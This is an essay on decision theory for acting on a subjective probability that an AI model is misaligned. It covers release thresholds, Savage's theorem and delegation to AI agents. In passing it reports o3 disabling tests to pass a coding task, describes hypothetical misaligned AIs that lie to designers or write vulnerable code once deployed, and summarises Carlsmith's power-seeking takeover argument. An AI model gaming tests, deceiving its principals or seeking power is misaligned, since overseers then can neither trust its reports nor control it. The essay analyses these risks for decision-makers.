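# Acting on subjective probabilities that an AI model is misaligned

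## What a probability about a model's alignment means, and the decision it feeds

An AI model is misaligned when it has dispositions that would lead it, in some situations it will encounter, to act against what its developers intend. No existing test can settle whether a large model has such dispositions, so the companies that train models and the governments that regulate them make decisions under uncertainty. Some of their advisers express that uncertainty as a probability that a particular model is misaligned, meaning their degree of belief that it is. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, addresses whether this probability can be used in a decision the same way as the odds of a die roll.

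The simplest case is a release decision. A company has trained a model, and the model has passed the company's checks. A reviewer who has read all the evidence reports a 2% probability that the model is misaligned. A manager must decide whether to release the model or hold it back.

A real review may not give a figure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". A manager who acts on those words still has to decide whether the risk is small enough, so the difficulty about the 2% arises here too.

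### Chance, frequency and credence

The reviewer's 2% is a degree of belief about one model, not a frequency observed across many. The decision concerns a single set of weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds, and those weights either have the disposition or don't. The company could in principle measure a frequency by repeating the training run a hundred times from different random starting points and counting the misaligned models. But it would need a reliable way to tell which models were misaligned, and if it had one, it could use it to examine the model it already has.

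A "probability" can be an objective chance, a frequency or a credence. A fair die's one-in-six chance of landing on four is an objective chance, fixed by the physical set-up and the same whoever is judging. A frequency is how often something happened within a particular group, called the reference class, such as the share of drivers of a certain age and record who made an insurance claim last year. One driver belongs to many such groups, with different claim rates. A credence, such as the reviewer's 2%, is a person's or organization's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.

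A long tradition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, defines a person's credence in a claim as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. On this definition, the reviewer regards 2 pence as the fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the model is misaligned. But a person may refuse to bet, or may ask more as a seller than they would pay as a buyer, and then no single price exists. Some bets are also worthless to the winner. During the solar eclipse of 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. A bet on catastrophic misalignment has a similar problem, and nobody can settle it if the misalignment stays hidden. For such reasons, some philosophers ask only what price a person regards as fair, whether or not they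 would take the bet.

Under a rule that the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no other evidence of how it turned out, should have a credence equal to that chance. The rule gives one in six for the die, but it gives no number for the finished model. Whatever chance there was in training has already played out, like a coin that has landed under a cup, and nobody knows what that chance was.

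CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses an altered die to separate randomness from ignorance. An observer has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the observer might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. The evidence supports only 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, because only one side is known to have a star. CSET calls this measure Belief. Its measure of how far a star remains possible, Plausibility, is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. The three answers differ because of the unseen sides. CSET judges that this kind of ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk. A finished model's disposition is already fixed, so uncertainty about it comes entirely from ignorance.

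### Aligned or misaligned as a "type"

In game theory, a party's "type" is a fixed characteristic that the others have to guess. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the term in a three-part paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967–68). He considers two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs or finances. What the first firm should charge depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it thinks the second believes about the first's costs, and so on without end.

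Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a lottery to the game before play begins. The lottery draws each firm's "type", which comprises its costs, its resources and what it knows about its rival. Both firms know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own type. Harsanyi also described the lottery more concretely, as drawing each player at random from an imaginary population that contains every possible type in the right proportions.

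We can picture the release decision in the same way, by imagining all the models that the company's methods might have produced, supposing that 2% of them are misaligned, and treating the finished model as a random draw from them. This population is imaginary, as it was for the firms, and the 2% is an assumption about it.

Recent work on AI borrows the device. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who consults an AI about which patients to treat. The aligned type reports the truth, while the misaligned type wants to hurt the designer and lies as far as it can without contradicting data the designer already has. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a company tests a coding assistant before release. The aligned type aims to write secure code, while the misaligned type prefers to write vulnerable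 code once deployed. The paper sets the probability of the misaligned type at 50%, a credence chosen for illustration, and calls it "our prior confidence".

Having only two types is a considerable simplification. Fudenberg and Liang's misaligned AI has preferences exactly opposed to the designer's. Actual models show milder failings. Kovařík and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which "solved" a hard coding task by disabling the tests. If such behaviour counts as misalignment, the right credence for o3 is close to 100%, and the loss from deploying it may be modest. The credence could be far lower and the loss far greater if "misaligned" covers only a model that would sabotage its developers. A reviewer's 2% therefore has no definite meaning until the reviewer says which dispositions it refers to, and the decision must then use the loss from those same dispositions.

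### The deployment threshold

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the model is misaligned. Deploying the model yields a benefit B if it is aligned and a loss L if it is misaligned, and withholding it yields 0 in both cases.

| | Model aligned (probability 1 − *p*) | Model misaligned (probability *p*) |
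|---|---|---|
| Deploy | B | −L |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of deploying is

(1 − *p*)B − *p*L = B − *p*(B + L).

This exceeds 0, the utility of withholding, whenever *p* is below

*p** = B / (B + L).

The deployment threshold is *p**. If B = 1 and L = 99, a misaligned model does ninety-nine times as much harm as an aligned one does good, and the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The expected utility of deploying is then 1 − 100*p*, so each additional percentage point of probability lowers it by 1, the entire benefit of an aligned model. At the reviewer's 2%, the expected utility is −1 and the manager should withhold the model, whereas at 0.5% it would be +0.5 and the manager should release it.

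The formula has a precursor in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. The reasoning is the same, except that a doctor treats above the threshold and a developer deploys below it. *Rational decision making in medicine*, a discussion of overuse and underuse of care, calls the threshold a critical link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the decision to act or not.

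*The threshold model revisited* presents the medical version with a separate utility for each of the four combinations of act and state. In these terms, B is how much better deploying is than withholding if the model is aligned, and L is how much better withholding is than deploying if it is misaligned. Because B and L are differences, setting the value of withholding to 0 is only a convention and does not imply that delay does no harm. If withholding the model would leave users with a worse product from a rival, B is higher. The derivation also assumes that the decision does not change *p*, a condition called act-state independence. This assumption is reasonable for releasing finished weights but less so for deciding to train them further.

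The threshold *p** falls as the loss L grows. If L is 49, *p** is 2%, exactly the reviewer's figure; if L is 999, *p** is 0.1%. People debating a release may therefore seem to disagree about probability when they actually disagree about the size of the loss.

L is also an average over what a misaligned model might do. Suppose such a model would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe whose harm is 990, and would otherwise do no net harm or good. Then L is 99, and a 2% credence in misalignment implies a 0.2% probability of catastrophe from a misaligned model. The two percentages are easy to confuse. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers submit structured arguments that their systems are safe, and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold for the probability that the systems cause a catastrophe during a period of deployment. This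 threshold cannot be used as *p** because it applies to catastrophe rather than misalignment, and it covers human misuse too. The paper also recommends lower thresholds for graver outcomes. The formula has the same effect, since doubling L roughly halves *p** when L is much larger than B.

At the other extreme, L can be negative. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that handing decisions to a misaligned agent can be rational if the agent has enough "reach", meaning access to sufficiently better decision problems than its principal would otherwise face. In that case the model is worth deploying even if it is misaligned, so even certainty of misalignment would not count against release.

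Fudenberg and Liang's medical example applies the threshold to less lopsided stakes. A risky treatment would help 40% of patients. The designer gains 1 for each patient rightly treated and loses 1 for each patient wrongly treated, so without further information the best policy is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. Suppose an attribute of the patients perfectly separates the 40% who need treatment from the 60% who do not. An aligned AI reports this, the designer treats exactly those 40%, and the average payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. The report matches the known total of 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie, treats the whole larger group, and gets an average payoff of −0.6. With B = 0.4 and L = 0.6, the designer should consult the AI if the probability of misalignment is below 40%.

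Fudenberg and Liang focus mainly on options between full trust and no trust. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, a designer can give the AI an attribute that separates 1% of the population from the other 99%, so that a misaligned AI can cause at most that 1% to be mistreated. A developer has similar intermediate options, such as releasing the model to only a few customers. The two-way formula omits these options, but a developer could compare each one with withholding the model in the same way, using its own B and L.

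### Estimates about one model and forecasts about humanity

The *p* in the formula concerns one model, whereas public discussion of AI more often features p(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI will bring about a global catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an unusually explicit example, based on an argument with six premises, each conditional on those before it. The premises are that (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that would; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion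 dollars of damage; (5) this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and (6) the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned a rough credence to each premise and arrived at about 5% for the whole, an estimate he called "highly-unstable" and raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

A forecast of global catastrophe is also a credence, but it covers decades, many developers and systems not yet built, and misalignment is only one part of it. A person can consistently put 10% on catastrophe by 2070 and 0.1% on dangerous misalignment in the model now awaiting release, if they are worried about its more capable successors. Someone else may be sure that a weak model is misaligned and still expect humanity to avoid catastrophe. Using the catastrophe forecast in the formula would give the same verdict on every model with the same stakes, whatever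 the evidence about each.

### The question and three answers to it

The formula gives the right answer, by the standard of expected utility, when *p* is a known chance. Suppose the company had a hundred models, knew that exactly two were misaligned, and picked one for release by a fair lottery. The manager would face a known 2% chance that the model was misaligned and would withhold it, because 2% is above the 1% threshold. The actual manager has only the reviewer's opinion. May a decision-maker use a credence as *p* and act as if it were a known chance?

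Harsanyi assumed that a player uses subjective probabilities exactly as they would use known objective probabilities of the same size, and that the difference between the two is "immaterial". He restricted this equivalence to the player who holds the probabilities, and it does not follow that it holds for anyone else. The restriction matters a good deal when several parties have a say. If a developer's credence that a model is misaligned is 0.5% and a regulator's is 2%, then under the same 1% threshold the developer would release the model and the regulator would forbid it.

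Three positions on the question have serious defenders. The first is that a decision-maker should use their best estimate as they would a known chance, a view supported by the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem about consistent preferences. The second is that such an estimate may guide a person's own choices but should not justify rules that a public authority imposes on others. The third is that when the evidence does not single out one number, the decision-maker should work with a range of probabilities or guard against the worst case.

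## The view that a best estimate should be used like a known chance

On the Bayesian view, a manager who must decide today should put her best estimate of *p* into the formula and follow the result, as she would if she had drawn the model from a population with known proportions. Bayesians hold that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and that rational choices maximize expected utility. They claim that a person with consistent preferences will act on a 2% credence in the same way as on a 2% chance, though they do not claim that the two are the same thing. Of the two classic arguments for this, Leonard Savage's derives probabilities from preferences alone, and Anscombe and Aumann's compares uncertain events with lotteries whose odds everyone knows.

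### Savage's theorem

Savage published his theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) lists the four parts of his set-up: possible states of the world, consequences, acts, and an ideally rational agent's preferences among the acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In the release decision, the states are "aligned" and "misaligned", and the acts are deploying and withholding. Savage asked what a person's preferences would have to be like for probabilities and utilities to exist, rather than assuming them at the start.

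His central condition is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence should play no part in the choice between them. Suppose the company has decided to release the model, and the manager is choosing whether to sell it through the company's own app or through partner firms. If the model turns out to be misaligned, the company will withdraw it, which will cost the same for either channel. If it is aligned, the app will earn more. The principle requires the manager to prefer the app, however much withdrawal costs. She would violate it if she chose the app when withdrawal cost a million pounds but the partners when it cost a billion.

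Many people break this rule in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, they can take a million pounds for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11% chance of a million or a 10% chance of five million. People often take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. The two choices differ only in an 89% portion of the probability, where both options pay a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Titelbaum, lists this kind of risk aversion among the problems for expected utility theory. Savage made the popular choices himself when Allais put them to him, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. A manager who would pay far more to remove the last percentage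 point of risk than to cut a risk from 90% to 89% has similar preferences, and a strict Bayesian has to conclude that she is mistaken too.

Savage derived subjective probabilities from preferences between bets. If someone would rather bet on the model being misaligned than on some other event, for the same prize, she regards misalignment as more probable than that event. Suppose she also regards all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails in ten coin tosses as equally probable. If she would rather bet on misalignment than on any 20 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 21 of them than on misalignment, her credence in misalignment is between 1.95% and 2.05%. More tosses would narrow the interval. The argument requires only that she be indifferent about which sequence to bet on, not that the coin have a known physical chance of landing heads.

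Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet all his conditions, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events so that, with a suitable scale of utilities, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. A manager with such preferences is therefore already using some value of *p* and comparing it with a threshold, even if she has never written the formula down.

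The theorem does not determine which probability she should use. Two managers who have read the same evidence can both satisfy every condition, even if one has a credence of 0.5% and the other 5%. The theorem also does not show that the probability is her actual degree of belief, only that she acts as if it were, because the same preferences may fit another measure of belief combined with another rule for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites work by Zynda and by Meacham and Weisberg on this problem.

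Savage's conditions also require preferences over every function from states to consequences, including impossible acts, such as one that would lead a model to sabotage its developers if it is aligned and serve them faithfully if it is misaligned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some regard these nonsensical acts as the main problem with the theorem. A manager can reasonably have no preference about something that could not happen. A defender of the theorem can reply that the manager should be able to extend her sensible preferences consistently to these acts, but this is weaker than claiming she already has all the preferences the theorem assumes.

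### Anscombe and Aumann's reference lottery

In 1963 Anscombe and Aumann found a shorter way to derive subjective probabilities by assuming that some chances are already known. They measured subjective probabilities against these objective ones (Bastianello and Vergopoulos 2023, *About Subjective Probability*). They called a gamble with known odds a "roulette lottery" and a gamble on an event without known odds, such as a race, a "horse lottery". A gamble can combine the two. In an example from HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, a bettor at the races receives any winnings as a voucher for a roulette bet instead of cash.

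In the release decision, the manager can measure her credence that the model is misaligned against an urn of 100 balls, some of them red. She can choose between two tickets for the same prize. One wins if the model is misaligned, and the other wins if a ball drawn at random is red. With one red ball in the urn she prefers the ticket on misalignment, and with three she prefers the ticket on the urn. With two she does not mind which ticket she gets, so by definition her credence in misalignment is 2%. *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of notes on the 1963 paper, defines the credence as a limit, the lowest chance of winning down to which the person still prefers the known lottery.

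So far this gives a number for only one pair of tickets. To extend it to every gamble, Anscombe and Aumann assumed that people maximize expected utility when the odds are known, even if the prizes are themselves tickets on uncertain events. They also assumed that one gamble is at least as good as another if it is at least as good however the race turns out, and that people don't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

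For example, a gamble might offer the manager a 30% chance of the prize if the model is misaligned and a 60% chance if it is aligned. If the order of the two stages does not matter, the organizers can spin the wheel first. She then has a 30% chance of getting a ticket that wins if the model is misaligned, a 60% chance of getting one that wins if it is aligned, and a 10% chance of getting nothing. On a scale where the prize is worth 1, the ticket on misalignment is worth 0.02, by the comparison with the urn. The ticket on alignment must be worth 0.98, because an even chance of getting one ticket or the other gives her a 50% chance of the prize whether or not the model is misaligned. The whole gamble is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.594, the same as if misalignment had a known chance of 2%.

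In this sense, a credence can work "as if" it were objective. If a choice that depends on whether the model is misaligned depended instead on a draw from the urn, the manager's preferences would stay the same. Deploying would be a gamble on the colour of the ball, still worth −1, and she would still withhold the model. She need not think that anything about the model is random.

The manager may have reached her 2% by comparing tickets for a bottle of wine, but under the theorem she must use the same 2% even when the loss is a catastrophe. Bayesians think this is correct, because the credence is about the model, and the stakes enter separately through B and L. People who prefer betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones, as many do in Daniel Ellsberg's examples, violate the theorem's assumptions. The argument gives them a reason to treat known and unknown odds alike only if they accept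 those assumptions as standards of rationality.

### When the estimate is spread over several values

Suppose a reviewer is unsure which probability to report because she cannot decide between two accounts of how the company's training methods work. A model with this test record has a 0.5% probability of being misaligned on the optimistic account and a 3.5% probability on the pessimistic one. She finds the accounts equally credible, so her overall credence is the average, 2%. The expected utility of deploying is B − *p*(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 99, this is +0.5 on the optimistic account and −2.5 on the pessimistic one, for an average of −1. Setting *p* to 2% also gives −1, because the formula is linear in *p*, so averaging the results is the same as using the average probability. The spread between the two probabilities doesn't affect the answer as long as their mean is 2%.

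A participant in an online debate about AI risk illustrated this view with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player does not know which. The player wins only if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The player should act on the midpoint, 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is then worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5, and the player should take it. Calculating the two cases separately gives the same answer, because the bet is worth −$19 if the chance is 1% and +$29 if it is 49%, which averages to +$5. Both calculations treat the two versions of coin B as equally probable, though the player knows only that it is one or the other. Critics of the Bayesian view question that assumption more than the averaging.

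The debate was about an essay written for a 2022 prize competition. Its author adapted the six steps of Carlsmith's argument and asked 42 people for a probability for each step. The author then picked one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The results averaged about 10%, but just over half were below 3%. The author preferred to summarize them with the geometric mean of the odds, about 1.6%, but argued that any single figure hides the distribution. A decision based on an average may suit none of the cases that were averaged.

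In the comments, the author added a case in which a bad electrician wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood. Those houses have a 50% annual risk of fire and the others have a 1% risk, which averages to 10% across the neighbourhood. An owner of a dangerous house should rewire it or sell, and an owner of a safe one needs to do very little, so no owner should take precautions suited to a 10% risk.

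Defenders of using the mean reply that this is a reason to find out who wired the house. An owner who can't find out, and must decide tonight whether to insure the house for a year, should pay as much as a known 10% risk would justify. They also note that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could come from an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a one-in-ten chance of a 99.1% risk and otherwise a 0.1% risk. These are equivalent for a single bet on the ball, but they differ if the bettor can learn which case applies or if a precaution affects only one stage of the draw.

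Some of the disagreement was about how to combine forecasts from different people, and several defenders of the mean accepted the geometric mean of the odds for that purpose. But using it on one's own uncertainty leads to bad bets. In the two-coin game, it puts the chance of winning at about 9%, which would lead the player to refuse a bet worth $5.

The mean is hardest to accept when the spread covers many orders of magnitude. Another post on the same forum imagines a cosmologist who has to estimate the probability that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. He has no idea, so he puts 1% on the probability being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% on the next order of magnitude, and so on up to 1% on its being between a tenth and one. The median of this spread is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is about 1 in 230, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the highest range. The cosmologist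 is appalled when a newspaper reports his prediction as "1 in 230". A commenter replied that he had picked a poor spread, and that any spread reduces to one number anyway. On this view, if he finds 1 in 230 absurd, he should admit that he never really believed there was a 1% chance of the risk being that high.

The same problem can arise in a release review. If a reviewer assigns 99% probability to a theory under which the model is almost certainly aligned and 1% to a theory under which it is almost certainly misaligned, her credence in misalignment is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from a theory she thinks is false. The averaging is correct, given her weights, but the decision depends on whether the unlikely theory deserves 1% or 0.1%, and she may have little evidence about which.

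### The conditions for the substitution

A credence can replace a known chance only under certain conditions, and a model release can fail each of them.

The credences must be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. Suppose the reviewer gives a 2% probability that the model is misaligned and a 3% probability that it is willing to sabotage its developers, which is one way of being misaligned. She would then sell a ticket that pays £1 if the model is misaligned for 2 pence, and buy one that pays £1 if it is willing to sabotage its developers for 3 pence. She would lose at least a penny in every case. The manager should check that her 2% is consistent with her other estimates before using it in the formula.

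The theorems also apply only to the preferences of a single decision-maker, either a person or an organization that acts as one. In the release decision, the reviewer supplies the probability and the manager supplies B and L, so the theorems apply only once the manager adopts the reviewer's credence as her own.

The choice of act must also not change the probabilities of the states, a condition called act-state independence. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy, where moving aboard does not make it more seaworthy. The condition fails if deploying a model includes letting customers train it further, and that would raise the probability of misalignment from 2% to 4%. The manager should then use 4% to calculate the value of deploying, which is −3. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* describes an alternative theory by Richard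 Jeffrey for such cases, in which each act has its own probabilities for the states.

A consequence must also have the same value in every state. This matters most when someone infers a credence from bets. Suppose a pound would be worth half as much to the manager if the model were misaligned. If her credence in misalignment were 2%, she would be indifferent between the ticket on misalignment and an urn with about one red ball in 100, and an observer would wrongly infer a credence of 1%. To avoid this error, the observer needs a prize whose value does not depend on whether the model is misaligned. In the formula, the manager should likewise value revenue at what it would be worth in the state where she receives it.

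B and L must cover everything that matters to the decision-maker. If the manager counts only the harm to the company and its customers, L might be 49 instead of 99, and she would no longer have a reason to withhold the model. She may also count the blame she would face for releasing a dangerous model based on a guess. However, the more such consequences she includes, the less the theory rules out, because almost any choice can look consistent if its consequences are described in the right way.

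The last condition is that no further information is worth gathering before the decision. Whether it holds depends on the spread of the possible estimates, which the mean leaves out. The undecided reviewer was torn between 0.5% and 3.5%, depending on which account of the training methods is correct. If a study could settle that, the manager could release the model on the optimistic account, for a gain of 0.5, and withhold it on the pessimistic one, for 0. Her expected utility before seeing the result would be 0.25, compared with 0 if she withholds the model now, so the study is worth up to a quarter of the benefit of an aligned model. It would be no use to a reviewer who was sure of a single account that gave 2%. The two reviewers have the same credence and should make the same choice if the decision cannot wait, but if it can, only the undecided reviewer has a reason to ask for the study.

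### Delegating decisions to an AI

A company can use the same theory to decide when to let an AI agent make choices. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Daniel Herrmann, B. A. Levinstein and three co-authors, considers a principal who may delegate decisions to an AI agent. She is uncertain about the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how closely its values match hers, and its reach. She delegates if, given her credences about all three, she expects to do better than by choosing for herself.

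In the paper's smallest example, the principal gives a 50% probability to each of two states, *a* and *b*. Suppose a piece of code is safe in *a* and has a flaw in *b*. Approving the code gains 1 in *a* and loses 1 in *b*, while rejecting it does the opposite, so both options have an expected value of 0 for her. The agent shares her values and has better information. It gives 80% probability to *a* when *a* is the true state, and 90% probability to *b* when *b* is the true state.

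| True state | Agent's expected value of approving | Agent's expected value of rejecting | Agent's choice | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (safe) | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Approve | 1 |
| *b* (flawed) | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Reject | 1 |

The agent is never certain, but it chooses correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal and deciding for herself is worth 0. A misaligned agent with the same beliefs and exactly opposite values would choose wrongly in both states, so delegating to it would be worth −1. With B = 1 and L = 1, the threshold formula implies that the principal should delegate if her credence that the agent is misaligned in this way is below 50%.

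In the example she could safely give an agent with her values any decision about these two states. Such confidence has an exact condition, which the paper takes from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues. The principal *totally trusts* the agent if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* too. In symbols, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

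E_principal[*X* | E_agent(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

The theorem is that a principal who shares the agent's values and faces the same problems is willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent.

The condition is so strict because a principal may be able to trust an overconfident agent with small decisions but not with large ones, even if it wants exactly what she wants. Suppose an agent is right about the code 95% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure. If a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, delegating is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the principal should delegate. Now suppose that approving safe code still gains 1, but approving flawed code loses 100 and rejecting code has a payoff of 0. When the agent thinks the code is safe, it expects 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 from approving and goes ahead. The principal knows the agent's record and expects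 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so she should not delegate this decision.

When values may differ too, the paper proves that willingness to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment. For every pair of acts, if the principal would strictly prefer one after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it as well. The proof shows that any disagreement can be used to construct a problem in which delegation can only hurt. If an agent with certain beliefs and values would choose the wrong one of two acts, the problem offers those two acts when the agent has those beliefs and values, and otherwise gives the same neutral result whichever act is chosen. The proof needs a rich set of acts, because it must be possible to combine any two of them in this way. Savage's theorem drew the objection about nonsensical acts for a similar reason. A company whose agent will only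 face a narrow range of problems need not meet so high a standard.

Bets on rain illustrate the weaker standard. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely, and someone will offer her a bet that costs *x* and returns 1 if it rains. The agent's probability of rain is either 60% or 40%. The principal believes that the agent is far too cautious, so that rain is certain when its probability is 60% and impossible when its probability is 40%. If *x* is 0.5, she expects the agent to accept only when it will rain, so delegating is worth 0.25 to her, while deciding on her own is worth 0. If *x* is 0.9, the agent refuses the bet whichever probability it has, as she would have done on her own. She never expects to do worse by delegating a bet on rain, whatever its price. Yet if she learned that the agent's probability was 60%, she would want to accept the bet at 0.9, and the agent would still refuse. This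 disagreement does not make delegation a mistake, because bets on rain are the only decisions at issue.

For a particular kind of decision, the principal can compare averages. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal, Alice, can open it or leave it. If she decides herself, she always opens it, for an average of 2. The agent, Bob, can first rule out one of the wrong values, but his preferences are distorted. With equal probability, he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Over the paper's twelve equally likely cases, his choices give Alice an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, which is less than 2, so she should not delegate. If Bob had her values, the same information would give her an average of 2.33. Delegating therefore gains her 0.33 if Bob is aligned and loses her 0.08 if he is misaligned. By the threshold formula,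 she should delegate if her credence that he is misaligned is below 80%.

The range of options an agent can reach can matter more than its beliefs or values. In a third example, Alice has three boxes available, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed and averages 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice would still delegate if Bob kept a fee smaller than the difference. Even an agent trying to minimize her payoff could be worth using, if its worst option were better for her than her own best option. But wider reach can also give an agent access to much worse options than any human has, and delegating to it then has a lower expected payoff than not delegating.

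All these results assume that the principal and the agent both maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, and that AI systems built on neural networks may have circular preferences or choose differently in different contexts. They defend the assumption as an ideal standard for the principal. They also argue that if delegating everything to a rational agent with visible reasoning is hard to justify, delegating everything to an opaque agent will be harder to justify. That is plausible, but the proof does not carry over unchanged, because it relies on the agent making the same choice between two acts when they appear in a new problem.

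The argument for delegating particular decisions assumes less about the agent. Suppose the agent in the code example approves and rejects correctly when a request is worded one way and always does the opposite when it is worded another way. No single set of values explains this behaviour. If the principal thinks that 30% of her requests will be worded the second way, she still expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from delegating, which is more than the 0 she expects from deciding for herself. She needs a probability for each thing the agent might do, but the agent doesn't have to be rational in any sense. The paper suggests she could learn these probabilities by trial and error when the stakes are low, but this becomes less feasible as the stakes rise.

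The assumption about the principal is harder to give up. Each calculation starts from the single probability she assigns to each state and each kind of agent, and assumes that she should choose the option with the best expected outcome. An opponent of the Bayesian view, who doubts that she has such probabilities or that she should choose this way, could accept every theorem in the paper and still decline to use it when deciding on a release.

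## The view that such estimates should not justify public rules

Some critics accept that a company may withhold its own model on the basis of a subjective probability, but reject a government ban on the same basis. A manager who withholds her company's model because she sees a 2% chance that it is misaligned has to justify the decision only within the company. A government that forbids the release imposes its estimate on a company and customers who may not share it.

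The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this position in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about forecasts that AI will cause human extinction, not about subjective probabilities that a particular model is misaligned. They object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people do. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts helpful.

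The argument combines a claim about accuracy, that nobody has a trustworthy method for estimating these probabilities, with a claim about legitimacy, that a government owes citizens reasons they can examine. Either claim could be true without the other. If a machine forecast catastrophes perfectly but gave no reasons, a minister who relied on it could not explain to a company why its product was illegal. A published calculation could show every step and still be wrong.

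### How a forecaster might convince a sceptic

A forecaster can base an estimate on past cases, a model of causes, or their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases well enough for their purposes, though their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose as the reference class. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent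 AI or lose control of it. They concede that choosing a comparison always takes some intuition, so the difference from car insurance is one of degree.

A model of causes can help estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large impacts they have never observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Researchers have no comparable model for AI. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but they cannot infer from this whether people would lose control of it.

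Good data on small events may not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a clear statistical pattern, and extending it to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A very slight downward bend in the trend would make the probability a thousand times smaller.

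The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Forecasters who cannot explain an estimate may still point to a good track record, as successful forecasters of political events do. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a track record does not justify estimates of extinction risk. First, skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Someone who had predicted many elections correctly would not be believable if they announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Second, a track record is a very poor measure of how well a forecaster handles rare events.

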